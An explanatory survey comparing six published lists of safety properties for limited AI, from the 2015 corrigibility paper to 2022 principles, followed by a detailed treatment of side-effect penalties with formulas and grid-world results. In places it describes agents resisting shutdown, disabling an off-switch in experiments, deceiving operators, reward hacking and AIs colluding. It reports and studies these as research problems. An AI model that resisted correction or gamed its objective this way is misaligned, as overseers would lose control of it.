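# Published lists of safety properties for limited AI, 2015–2023, compared item by item

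## Limited AI and the six lists compared

A limited AI is an AI system, possibly a very capable one, designed to carry out bounded tasks rather than pursue open-ended goals. A machine-translation program is a limited AI. A future system that could design drugs better than any laboratory would also be one, provided it delivered the requested design and then stopped. The idea attracts people who work on AI safety because nobody knows how to write down everything humans value in a form that a machine could pursue, and perhaps nobody has to if the system only ever does one bounded job at a time.

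Between 2015 and 2022, researchers drew up several lists of the properties that would make a powerful AI safe to use for bounded work. Six of these lists overlap heavily, although different names for the same properties hide much of the overlap.

An *objective function* is a mathematical rule that scores outcomes, and a system's training or planning aims to maximise that score. *Reward* is the score a learning system receives at each step as it acts, and it shapes which actions the system comes to favour. An *operator* is the human who instructs and oversees a system and may correct or stop it. For an office-cleaning robot, the objective function might give a higher score the fewer messes remain at the end of the day, the reward might be one point per mess cleared, and the operator is whoever can tell the robot to leave a desk alone.

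### Painting every car pink

In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the long-term safety of AI, explained the idea of limited AI with a deliberately silly order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. He called a system that would take such an order a *task AGI*. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) can learn and reason across as many fields as a person can, and a task AGI is an AGI that carries out a series of human orders, each of limited scope. A *safe* task AGI paints the cars and does nothing else of consequence.

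The first difficulty is giving the system its goal. Suppose the operator holds a photograph of a pink car up to a webcam. The system receives only pixels, and several goals that don't involve paint fit that input equally well, such as more pink pixels in the camera's future readings, the operator holding up pictures more often, or more people photographing cars. Even if the system has learned the right concept, its builders still have to connect its planning component to that concept rather than to a similar one.

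Even if designers manage to give a system the goal of painting all cars pink, it could paint every car and then fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, or build a second AI that does so. It could paint everything it finds, in case any of it counts as a car. It could paint the cars white and light them pink, because white paint costs less. Telling it to change as little else as possible creates new loopholes, since it might keep its surroundings from changing at all, or alter people's brains so that nobody notices the paint.

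There are also more ordinary hazards, such as people standing between the sprayer and the car, or the cheapest paint being poisonous. The operator also needs an abort button that does more than switch off one computer. If the system has released self-replicating machines to do the painting, the button must stop them too. The system should not improve itself or take control of resources beyond what the painting needs, and it should check with the operator before developing a new technology or taking over a new resource.

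Yudkowsky offered this as a preliminary sample, but it already touches on most of what the six lists cover. It also shows the kind of failure the lists address. In each case, the system succeeds at something slightly different from what the operator meant, without malfunctioning or bearing anyone ill will.

### Genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier called a system that waits for orders and carries them out a "genie". He contrasted it with a "sovereign", an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of large and long-term aims. A sovereign would need a nearly complete account of what is worth pursuing, because it does not come back for further instructions. Yudkowsky gave four reasons for thinking a task AGI easier to make safe:

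1. It can ask. The system can put questions to its operators before and during the job. This helps only if the system recognises an ambiguous situation when it meets one.
2. Its tasks end. A bounded task takes a limited amount of effort inside a limited region of space and time. For this to hold, the objective must stop rising once the job is complete. "Every car is pink" has a finish, and "as much pink as possible" does not.
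3. It can be weaker. A sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit, whereas a task AGI needs only enough ability for its tasks. How to hold a system at that level is itself an unsolved problem.
4. It needs a shorter specification. Describing a safe cure for cancer, with no dead patients and no nasty side effects, is hard. Describing all of human value is probably harder.

Each of these reasons depends on a property that someone still has to build, so they work better as requirements than as evidence that limited AI is safe. Yudkowsky did not rate the gain very highly. He thought that moving from a sovereign to a task AGI might turn an impossible problem into an insanely difficult one. The argument also assumes that operators can find a task that is both bounded and valuable enough to make a large difference to the world. If no such task exists, the limits make the system safer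 but remove the reason for building it.

He also saw a disadvantage in task AGI. Its operators are tempted to misuse it for as long as they use it, while the temptation to misuse a sovereign comes mainly during its development, when its programmers and users may not yet have any special power over others. He advised researchers to think about sovereigns first, list everything that could go wrong, and only then check which problems become easier for a task AGI, because people who start with the easier case tend to dismiss problems too early. The same caution applies to any list of safety properties for limited AI, since an item may be missing either because the limits made it unnecessary or because the writer did not think of it.

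Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that general capability can come from a growing collection of *services* rather than from a general agent that builders then limit. Each service is a separate system that performs some kind of task, and some services develop new ones. His standard example is language translation. A translation system maps one text to another in a bounded episode, and it could draw on superhuman knowledge of psychology or geophysics without acquiring any plans for the world. Drexler thinks good engineering mostly produces limits anyway, whereas Yudkowsky thinks builders must work out how to impose them. Their lists still contain some similar entries, for quite different reasons.

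### The six lists

The oldest list is in *Corrigibility* (2015), a workshop paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The workshop took place in January 2015, but MIRI's *New paper* (2014) shows that the text was public by 18 October 2014. *Corrigibility* defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist.

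*Corrigibility* (2015) contains two sets of requirements that are easily confused. Four describe corrigible behaviour in general: the system tolerates correction and shutdown, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves its own corrigibility in any successor. The other five belong to a toy problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and constrain the agent's utility function $U$, which is an objective function over the outcomes of its actions. As restated in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), the designer has to build $U$ from a function $U_N$ for normal operation and a function $U_S$ that defines shutdown behaviour. The agent must follow $U_S$ once the button is pressed, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, ensure that any further agents it builds also obey the button,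 and maximise $U_N$ in all other circumstances. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes much the same distinction, and treats non-deception and the repair and preservation of safety measures as outside the shutdown problem proper.

Yudkowsky's task-AGI list is an unfinished working document that dates from March and April 2016 and appeared on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. He explained five problems at some length and then named a series of others with hardly any comment. A companion page on task AGI adds a few more.

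Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, who worked at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. The paper covers accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of machine-learning systems. They thought that talk of superintelligence led to needless speculation, so they picked problems that researchers could experiment on at once. The paper does not name limited AI as its subject, but it belongs in this comparison because its running example, an office-cleaning robot, is a limited AI in the plainest sense, and because its five problems are ways in which a bounded task goes wrong.

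A month later, MIRI researchers Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch published their own agenda. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* set out eight research topics. They wanted design principles that would keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as those systems became much more capable. They therefore didn't count a method as a solution in the long run if it worked only because the system had failed to discover some fact or think of some strategy. They wrote that their eight topics were not exhaustive and overlapped a fair amount with the concrete problems.

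Drexler's report does not list or number its safety properties. It has forty sections, which he had circulated as separate documents between December 2016 and November 2018. (The passage headed "Desiderata" is part of a section on interim safety guidelines.) Eight properties nevertheless recur in the text, and most of them are easy to confirm. Drexler describes a typical service as having bounded tasks and bounded resources and time. A section of the introduction covers keeping development separate from deployed products, so that developers can test a stable product thoroughly before anyone uses it. He argues that systems with opaque internals can still have functional transparency, because outsiders know their history, resources and communication channels. Whole sections deal with preventing collusion between systems, with human oversight, and with predictive models of what humans approve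 of.

The remaining property, restricted knowledge and domain, fits less well. Drexler holds that restricting information at a system's boundaries constrains what it can do, but also that a system can keep to its task without any limit on its knowledge of the world. The translation example depends on this second claim. He therefore treats restriction as a control developers can use, not as a condition of safety.

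Yudkowsky published the last list in 2022 inside a collaborative online novel, *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*, one of whose characters comes from an invented civilisation named dath ilan. That civilisation has decided against building a limited AI "just in case" but has worked out the theory so that it could build one quickly. The list gives the principles its engineers would use for this machine, which they call the Thing. Readers soon reposted the passage outside the novel. *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility* (Udell, 2022) appeared on 22 September, and another repost, *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, reproduces the entries in full with a short summary of each. Although the setting is fictional, the entries read as engineering advice, and most come with reasons.

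The text lists fifteen principles and a sixteenth entry of a different kind, the "hard problem of corrigibility". This is the idea of a machine that understands corrigibility as a single general concept and could invent the principles its builders forgot. The engineers in the story advise against trying to build this in if time is short. A few names differ between the full text and the summary. For example, "separate superior questioners" in the full text becomes "separate questioners" in the summary.

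| List | Date | Authors | Purpose | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 corrigibility desiderata | January 2015 | Soares and colleagues | Make an agent cooperate with correction and shutdown | *General:* tolerate or assist correction and shutdown; no manipulation or deception; repair safety measures or report the breakage; preserve corrigibility in successors. *For the shutdown button:* shut down on the press; no incentive to prevent the press; no incentive to cause it; subagents and successors obey too; otherwise pursue the normal goal |
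| Task-AGI list | March–April 2016 | Yudkowsky | Collect problems in task-AGI safety that are ready for technical research | *Explained:* conservatism; safe impact measure; identifying ambiguous inductions; mild optimization; "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". *Named only:* task identification; hooking up a directable optimization to an identified task; training protocols; safe imitation for act-based agents; typicality; plan transparency; epistemic-only hypotheticals. *Companion page:* oracle utility functions; effable optimization; online checkability; transparency; Do What I Mean |
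| Concrete Problems five | June 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Identify practical causes of accidents in machine learning | Avoiding negative side effects; avoiding reward hacking; scalable oversight; safe exploration; robustness to distributional shift |
| MIRI eight | July 2016 | Taylor and colleagues | Find design principles that keep ever more capable learning systems aligned with their operators' interests | Inductive ambiguity identification; robust human imitation; informed oversight; generalizable environmental goals; conservative concepts; impact measures; mild optimization; averting instrumental incentives |
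| Services list | 2019 | Drexler | Recast advanced AI as a collection of task-performing services | Bounded tasks; bounded resources and time; restricted knowledge and domain; development kept separate from deployment; functional transparency; no collusion between systems; human oversight; predictive models of human approval |
| 2022 corrigibility principles | 2022 | Yudkowsky | Guide builders who must make a limited and imperfect system quickly | Unpersonhood; taskishness; mild optimization; bounded utilities and log-probabilities; low impact; myopia; separate superior questioners; conservatism; conceptual legibility; operator-looping; whitelisting; shutdownability/abortability; behaviorism; design-space anti-optimization separation; domaining. *Sixteenth entry, which the text advises against building in:* the hard problem of corrigibility |

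Yudkowsky wrote or co-wrote four of the six lists. Of the other two, at least the concrete problems list is not wholly separate from these four. When MIRI announced its agenda in May 2016, it credited Yudkowsky and Christiano with seeding many of the ideas and thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussions.

### What kind of thing is on each list

Anyone who lines up these entries in rows runs into a problem, because they are not all the same kind of thing.

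The general items in the 2015 paper are behaviours that an observer could in principle check, such as whether a system deceives its programmers. The conditions on $U$ instead constrain the mathematical object that produces the behaviour.

The eight items on the MIRI list and the five in Concrete Problems are research problems. Taylor and colleagues phrase theirs as questions, nearly all beginning "How can", and group them under the two broad aims of stating the intended goal correctly and limiting the damage when the statement is wrong. They admit that the distinction between the two can be unclear. Amodei and colleagues group theirs by the source of the error. Side effects and reward hacking arise when the designer has written the wrong objective function. Scalable oversight concerns a designer who can judge the right objective but lacks the resources to do so often. Safe exploration and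 distributional shift cover cases in which the objective is correct but learning goes wrong.

This second scheme sorts failures by cause, so failures that look identical from the outside can fall under different headings. For example, a cleaning robot might throw away somebody's phone because its trainers lacked the resources to answer enough questions about which objects belong to people, which is a failure of oversight. The same mistake could also happen because the offices in its training contained no phones, which is distributional shift.

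Yudkowsky's task-AGI list mixes properties that a finished system might have, such as mild optimization, with things researchers need to work out, such as training protocols. The 2022 entries are more uniform. Most are instructions for building a system, such as using a separate instance for each stage of the work, letting operators do the dangerous steps themselves where they can, and drawing every internal boundary by listing what is allowed in. Some have no behavioural counterpart. The principle of design-space separation, for instance, forbids a design close to a catastrophic one, such as a machine that a single flipped sign would turn against everything its operators value. Until the sign flips, nobody watching the machine could tell whether its builders had followed the principle.

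Drexler's entries are mainly claims about how AI will develop and what developers will find economical. He says his model is both descriptive and prescriptive, so keeping development separate from deployment is both a forecast and a recommendation. If developers build self-modifying general agents after all, the forecast will have failed, but the recommendation will be as good as before.

### MIRI's eight topics, May and July 2016

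Names cause a separate difficulty because they can change quickly. MIRI's May announcement described eight problems, and its July paper covered recognisably the same eight topics, but five of the names had changed and four of the entries had moved.

| July 2016 (Taylor and colleagues) | May 2016 (MIRI) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inductive ambiguity identification | 1. Inductive ambiguity detection | Name |
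| 2. Robust human imitation | 3. Safe training procedures for human-imitators | Name and place |
| 3. Informed oversight | 2. Informed oversight | Place |
| 4. Generalizable environmental goals | 5. Specifying environmental goals using sensory data | Name and place |
| 5. Conservative concepts | 4. Conservative concepts | Place |
| 6. Impact measures | 6. Low-impact agents | Name |
| 7. Mild optimization | 7. Mild optimization | Nothing |
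| 8. Averting instrumental incentives | 8. Averting instrumental pressures | Name |

The reordering consists of two swaps between neighbouring entries, so it probably does not signal a change of priorities. However, a reference to MIRI's "fourth problem" is now ambiguous unless it includes the month. The stated source of the first entry's new name is a 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The change from "pressures" to "incentives" looks like a matter of taste.

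Other changes are slightly more substantive. "Low-impact agents" refers to a kind of system, while "impact measures" refers to the penalty terms meant to produce one, and the July question is about which of these terms would work. In the May version of informed oversight, the learner outputs a report alongside each action to help a human judge it. The July version is broader and covers any training that leads the system to act in ways that help an overseer assess it. For the last entry, the examples in the May text are resource-gathering and shutdown, while the July question starts with manipulation and deception of the operators.

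The framing also changed. In May, MIRI described the work as research into task AI, which carries out instructed tasks of limited scope and settles for a good enough result, and contrasted it with Bostrom's sovereign. The July introduction uses neither term. It refers to objective functions and operators, and its example is a system that has to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic. In the programme's title, "value alignment" became "alignment". Someone who read only the July paper might not realise that the programme began as one on limited AI.

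### The matching rule

Since headings shift this easily, we have to compare the items by behaviour. For each pair, we consider what a system would do if its builders had fully succeeded with one of the items, and we reach one of four possible verdicts.

- **Same:** both items describe the same behaviour, so success with either one is success with the other. Mild optimization in the MIRI eight and in the 2022 principles is a clear case, because in both the system stops once it has an adequate result.
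- **Part:** one item contains the other, so success with the larger brings the smaller along, and the reverse does not hold. Taylor and colleagues supply an example when they describe corrigibility as a subproblem of averting instrumental incentives.
- **Means:** one item is a technique for achieving the other, and some different technique might do as well. Drexler's predictive models of human approval are a means to human oversight. Overseers can use such models, and they can also manage without them.
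- **Absent:** nothing on the list corresponds. The 2022 principle of unpersonhood, under which the machine must have no conscious experience, has no counterpart among the items of the other five lists.

"Part" and "means" are the verdicts easiest to confuse. An item is a part rather than a means if the larger goal could not be reached without it.

The same word can mean different things in different lists. "Conservative concepts" in the MIRI eight concerns how a classifier sets the boundaries of a category, while "conservatism" in the 2022 principles is mainly about solving problems with ordinary objects and unsurprising plans. "Corrigibility" has also broadened. It meant cooperation with correction in 2015, but by 2022 it was the heading for a list that includes low impact and mild optimization. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, likewise builds a corrigible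 agent from deference, preserved access to the off-switch, truthfulness, low-impact behaviour and a bounded task reward.

Applying the rule requires first restating each entry as a behaviour. A MIRI question becomes the behaviour that a good answer would make possible. Drexler's claim that collusion among AI systems is readily avoidable becomes "the systems do not collude". This conversion leaves out the author's view of how hard the behaviour is to achieve. Taylor and colleagues pose open problems, Drexler often argues that a problem is tractable, and the engineers of dath ilan regard a working off-switch as so elementary that anyone who cannot build one should not be building the machine. "Same" therefore means that two lists cover the same behaviour, though their authors may disagree completely about whether anyone knows how to produce it.

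## Avoiding side effects: low impact and impact measures

An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption there for a tiny gain on its task. Amodei and colleagues illustrated these negative side effects with a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on where the box ends up, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going round takes longer. Its designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but couldn't list everything else the robot might damage, such as electrical sockets and walls.

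Four of the six lists have an entry on limiting side effects: "avoiding negative side effects" in Concrete Problems, "safe impact measure" on the task-AGI list, "impact measures" in the MIRI eight and "low impact" among the 2022 principles. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, wanted an agent that avoids large bad effects at least partly by avoiding all large effects. Taylor and colleagues asked for a penalty on "unnecessary" large side effects, such as stripping nearby houses for building materials. The 2022 entry describes a solution that changes little else except through effects that come with any non-extreme way of doing the task. It adds that this is much easier to say in words than in mathematics.

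Most attempts at the mathematics have the same form. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the action led to, $s'_{t+1}$ is a *baseline* state, $d$ measures how far the two states differ, and $\beta$ sets how much the difference matters. This version comes from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which also explains the choice of a penalty over a ban. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitable $\beta$, the reward for making the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving a few seconds by walking through the vase is smaller than the penalty for breaking it.

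The designer therefore has to choose a baseline and a way to measure deviation from it. Both choices turn out to be hard.

### The starting state and the null policy

Amodei and colleagues called it very naive to penalize an agent for any difference from the obvious baseline, $s_0$, the state of the world when the agent started. The penalty includes changes the agent didn't cause, so the agent has an incentive to prevent those too. The size of the penalty also depends on how the designer represents the world. For example, a spinning fan might count as a constant feature of the room or as a constant disturbance.

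Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world to show the problem. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the sushi. An agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone. Under two fairly refined deviation measures, agents with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would have changed the world irreversibly by eating it.

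The usual fix is to compare the world with what would have happened under a *null policy*, where the agent does nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal no longer counts. But doing nothing can be dangerous. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box drops it. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent driving the car would get no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, since the crash would have spilled it too. Amodei and colleagues suggested using a known safe but mediocre policy as the baseline instead, which works if one already exists for the task.

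Using the null policy as the baseline also gives the agent an incentive to undo what it was rewarded for, which is called *offsetting*. Suppose the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) used a *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent this, comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The rescue is penalized once, and from then on the intact vase is part of the baseline.

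This has its own drawback, because it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing breaks at first, and by the time the vase falls off, the baseline also includes the fall. The agent therefore has to simulate a period of inaction from both states and compare the outcomes.

### Comparing whole futures

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, chose an even more thorough null policy, in which nobody ever turns the AI on. To give this case a real probability, they imagined the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal arrives. The AI then maximises

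$$U = u - \mu R, \qquad R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|$$

where $u$ is its ordinary goal, $\mu$ is the weight on impact, and $V_w$ is a long vector that describes a possible world $w$. Their sample entries for the vector are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. None of these has to matter in itself. The hope is that with millions or billions of such variables, an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. Taylor and colleagues restated the idea as a distance between two probability distributions over outcomes, and suggested the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability one would have to shift, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

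Because $R$ compares probabilities, it can exclude accidents that nobody could foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. The consequences are large, but they should not count as high impact, since any small event could have tipped the result. Yudkowsky's page *low impact* raises a concern about this, asking whether it would be acceptable to release a poison as long as you didn't know who it would hurt.

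The sources also disagree about whether to bound the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein bounded $u$ so that no success at the task could outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact. They left $R$ unbounded in general, although the version above never exceeds 1. The 2022 entry requires the penalty to be bounded too, probably for the reason Yudkowsky had given earlier. If a penalty can grow without limit, an agent may spend all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of huge penalties and never get round to the task.

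Designers must also choose $\mu$, the weight on the impact penalty. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to being dangerous, and that there might be no safe setting at all. Even the news that the AI had acted could affect economic policy or the future of AI research.

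"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" describes ways to make exceptions for particular effects. In one example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at an asteroid approaching Earth. Alice calculates one coordinate on the assumption that Bob is off, and Bob calculates the other on the assumption that Alice is off. Each coordinate would have little impact by itself because the laser would miss, but together they deflect the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can observe that the other is running.

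### Penalising influence

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising an agent for what it *could* do. People might not want a cleaning robot to bring a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. A standard measure of such potential is *empowerment*, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and the future state of its environment. It measures, in bits, how much the agent can reliably control that state through its choice of actions.

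Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its environment, which is the wrong quantity to penalize when the aim is to limit impact. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. A robot that can step onto any of eight squares in an empty room has three bits, so the penalty would treat it as more influential. If an onlooker writes down everything an agent does, the agent has maximum empowerment, even if nothing else changes. The penalty can even give an agent a reason to smash a vase now, because doing so removes the option of smashing it later.

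### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues began with the reachability of one state from another:

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}$$

This $R$ is unrelated to the penalty in the previous formula. $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps from state $x$ to state $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count as less reachable. If $\gamma_r = 1$, the formula gives the probability that the agent can reach $y$ from $x$ at all.

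A simple penalty would be $1 - R(s_t;s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But a single irreversible act makes the baseline unreachable and takes this penalty to its maximum. A robot that has broken one vase can then break ninety-nine more for free. *Relative reachability* instead takes the average loss over all $m$ possible states $z_1,\dots,z_m$, and counts a gain as zero:

$$\text{penalty}_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big\{0,\;R(s'_t;z_i)-R(s_t;z_i)\big\}$$

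*Attainable utility preservation* considers goals in place of states. The designer supplies $n$ auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which can have nothing to do with the task. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued $R_i$ as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. In the version from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent receives

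$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. The bars mean that an agent pays for gaining ability as well as for losing it. This looks odd until one thinks about an off-switch. If inaction leads to shutdown, then disabling the switch leaves the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

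A small example shows how the two methods work. A robot in a two-by-two room starts in square A and has to reach B, the square next to it. A vase stands between them and breaks if the robot crosses directly. The detour through the other two squares, C and D, takes three steps instead of one. The robot gets 10 points for reaching B and loses 1 point for each step. Without a penalty for side effects, it breaks the vase, because crossing directly scores 9 and the detour scores 7.

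The robot has four possible positions and the vase has two conditions, which makes eight states. The robot can reach all eight while the vase is whole, but only four once it is broken. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and the stepwise baseline, crossing therefore incurs a one-time penalty of $4/8 = 0.5$. The detour incurs no penalty, because the robot can undo every step. The detour is the better choice when $\beta$ exceeds 4.

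For attainable utility, suppose two auxiliary rewards each give 1 point per time step, one while the vase is whole and the other while the robot is in B, with a discount of 0.9. Their values are 10 and 8.1 if the robot waits in A, and 1 and 9 if it crosses, so the average change is $(9 + 0.9)/2 = 4.95$. On the detour, only the second value changes, by 0.81, 0.81 and 0.9 in turn, for a total penalty of $(0.81 + 0.81 + 0.9)/2 = 1.26$.

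| Route | Task reward | Relative reachability penalty | Total with $\beta=10$ | Attainable utility penalty | Total with $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across, breaking the vase | 9 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.95 | 4.05 |
| Round, sparing it | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1.26 | 5.74 |

The example is favorable to both methods. An auxiliary goal of keeping the vase whole already specifies the right behavior, and the case for attainable utility depends on whether goals chosen at random also work. Relative reachability looks worse if there are a hundred vases. Each breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the penalty is 0.5 for the first vase, 0.25 for the second and less than 0.0005 for the eleventh. After ten vases, the robot can break the rest with almost no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states people value, which could help here, but then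 the system has to learn some human values after all.

### Results in grid worlds and SafeLife

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested agents in five small grid worlds. They gave the attainable-utility agent randomly generated auxiliary goals and a perfect model of its world.

| Agent | Keeps a crate out of a corner | Avoids bumping into a human | Leaves the off-switch alone | Does not offset | Does not interfere |
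|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, 2018 form | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent without a penalty passed the last two tests because offsetting and interference are faults that badly designed penalties introduce. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and the absolute value, so the table is better evidence for those two design choices than for using auxiliary goals instead of states. Random goals did surprisingly well, though, and five were enough in the crate world.

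The off-switch result depended on the model. An agent that compared only the next step with inaction disabled the switch, because shutdown lay two steps ahead and the comparison left out most of the loss. With the experiments' discount of 0.996 and an auxiliary goal of staying on, such an agent would receive a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas the proper comparison with shutdown gives 250.

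These worlds have a few dozen states. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) offered a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and a separate score records the damage to green patterns that the reward ignores. They called side effects a large and unsolved problem and thought both methods needed more research before either could handle large, changing worlds.

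A year later, Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility there with a single auxiliary goal, taken from a neural network trained on 100,000 steps of random exploration. They compared the resulting agent with one trained without a penalty by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| SafeLife task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static world | Higher | 28% |
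| Remove patterns, static world | About equal | About 75% |
| Build patterns, static world with more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, changing world | 111% | 39% |

These are good results for such a crude goal, though they vary a lot between tasks. An agent with a simple penalty on distance from the starting state did better on side effects in the second and third tasks, but earned somewhat less reward. In the changing world, that agent wandered about and usually earned nothing. When the researchers raised the weight on attainable utility far enough, their own agent stopped moving. They also tested the agents mainly in the environments where the agents had trained.

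The SafeLife results are weak evidence about whether the same penalties would work for a language-model agent that edits files and answers messages. All these agents were trained from scratch in a grid world. A language-model agent has no ready-made list of states to average over, and doing nothing is not neutral if somebody is waiting for a reply.

### The house nobody may enter

Several warnings in the lists concern agents that achieve a low impact score in a terrible way. Yudkowsky considered an AI told to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything as it would otherwise have been, or control the weather so that its later actions no longer disturb it. It might kill enough people to keep the death rate constant. The 2022 entry has a smaller version of this, in which the patient dies after the cure. As with the pink cars, the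 AI might also alter people's brains, here so that its programmers behave as if it had done nothing. Part of the problem is that the agent minimises impact too hard, which falls under mild optimization.

*Low impact* also describes a failure that Armstrong first noticed, which can occur without extreme effort by an AI. Two AIs have the same task, and either would finish it if the other stopped. Each calculates that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so each scores its impact as close to zero, however large their combined impact is.

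Taylor and colleagues' house example seems the most damaging, because the impact measure penalizes the effects people wanted. A system has to build a house for its operator with low impact. The operator would then live there for years, which would affect the operator's career and the local economy, and all of these effects count as impact. The system can lower its impact score by building the house and keeping the operator out. A stepwise baseline does not clearly solve this. It removes the reason to evict the operator later, but if the penalty includes delayed effects, a house without a door may still be penalized less than a house with one.

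Taylor and colleagues suggested exempting whatever the finished house causes. They admitted that this fits imperfectly, because it would exempt the collapse of a badly designed house but not the money spent on materials, which is acceptable. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about cars painted with self-replicating pink nanomachines, since the replication is a consequence of the paint job. He considered allowing only the effects that most ways of doing a task would have, which would allow people to see that the car is pink but would not allow nanomachines to consume bystanders. The 2022 entry relies on much the same idea, although Yudkowsky had already found a difficulty with it. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to release as little radioactivity as possible, not a typical amount.

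### Bad effects or large effects

Concrete Problems is about negative side effects. Amodei and colleagues wrote that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. They expected side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want. Yudkowsky targets every large effect, hoping that "large" is a much simpler idea than "bad". Armstrong and Levinstein conceded that they wanted low *negative* impact, but settled for low impact because nobody can define "negative" in advance. Victoria Krakovna made a similar case on the podcast AXRP (2021), calling the work "minimalistic value alignment".

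Avoiding negative side effects and having low impact are different properties, and neither implies the other. If an office-cleaning robot doubles the city's water supply unasked and harms nobody, it has a huge impact but no negative side effects. If it chips a cup, the effect is negative but the impact is tiny. Low impact is best described as a means to avoiding harm. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) treats it that way, proposing an impact penalty as one of several approaches, alongside learning what other people want. The difference matters a good deal for limited AI because a robot that makes large improvements nobody requested is relying on its own judgement of what is good, which limited AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

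People still dispute whether a separate impact measure is needed. In the discussion under *low impact*, one commenter argued that a system could learn to predict which changes people would object to. If it could recognise big changes and 1% of them mattered, it could at least give every big change a 1% chance of mattering. Yudkowsky replied that people can check only so much. Ten checkers who each make 40 quick checks a day get through 400 items, so they would miss a catastrophe that was thousandth on the list. He also proposed a more modest use for an impact measure, sorting a plan's effects by size for the operators to review. This looks like the most promising use, because the operators can approve a family moving into a house even if no formula could classify that as acceptable.

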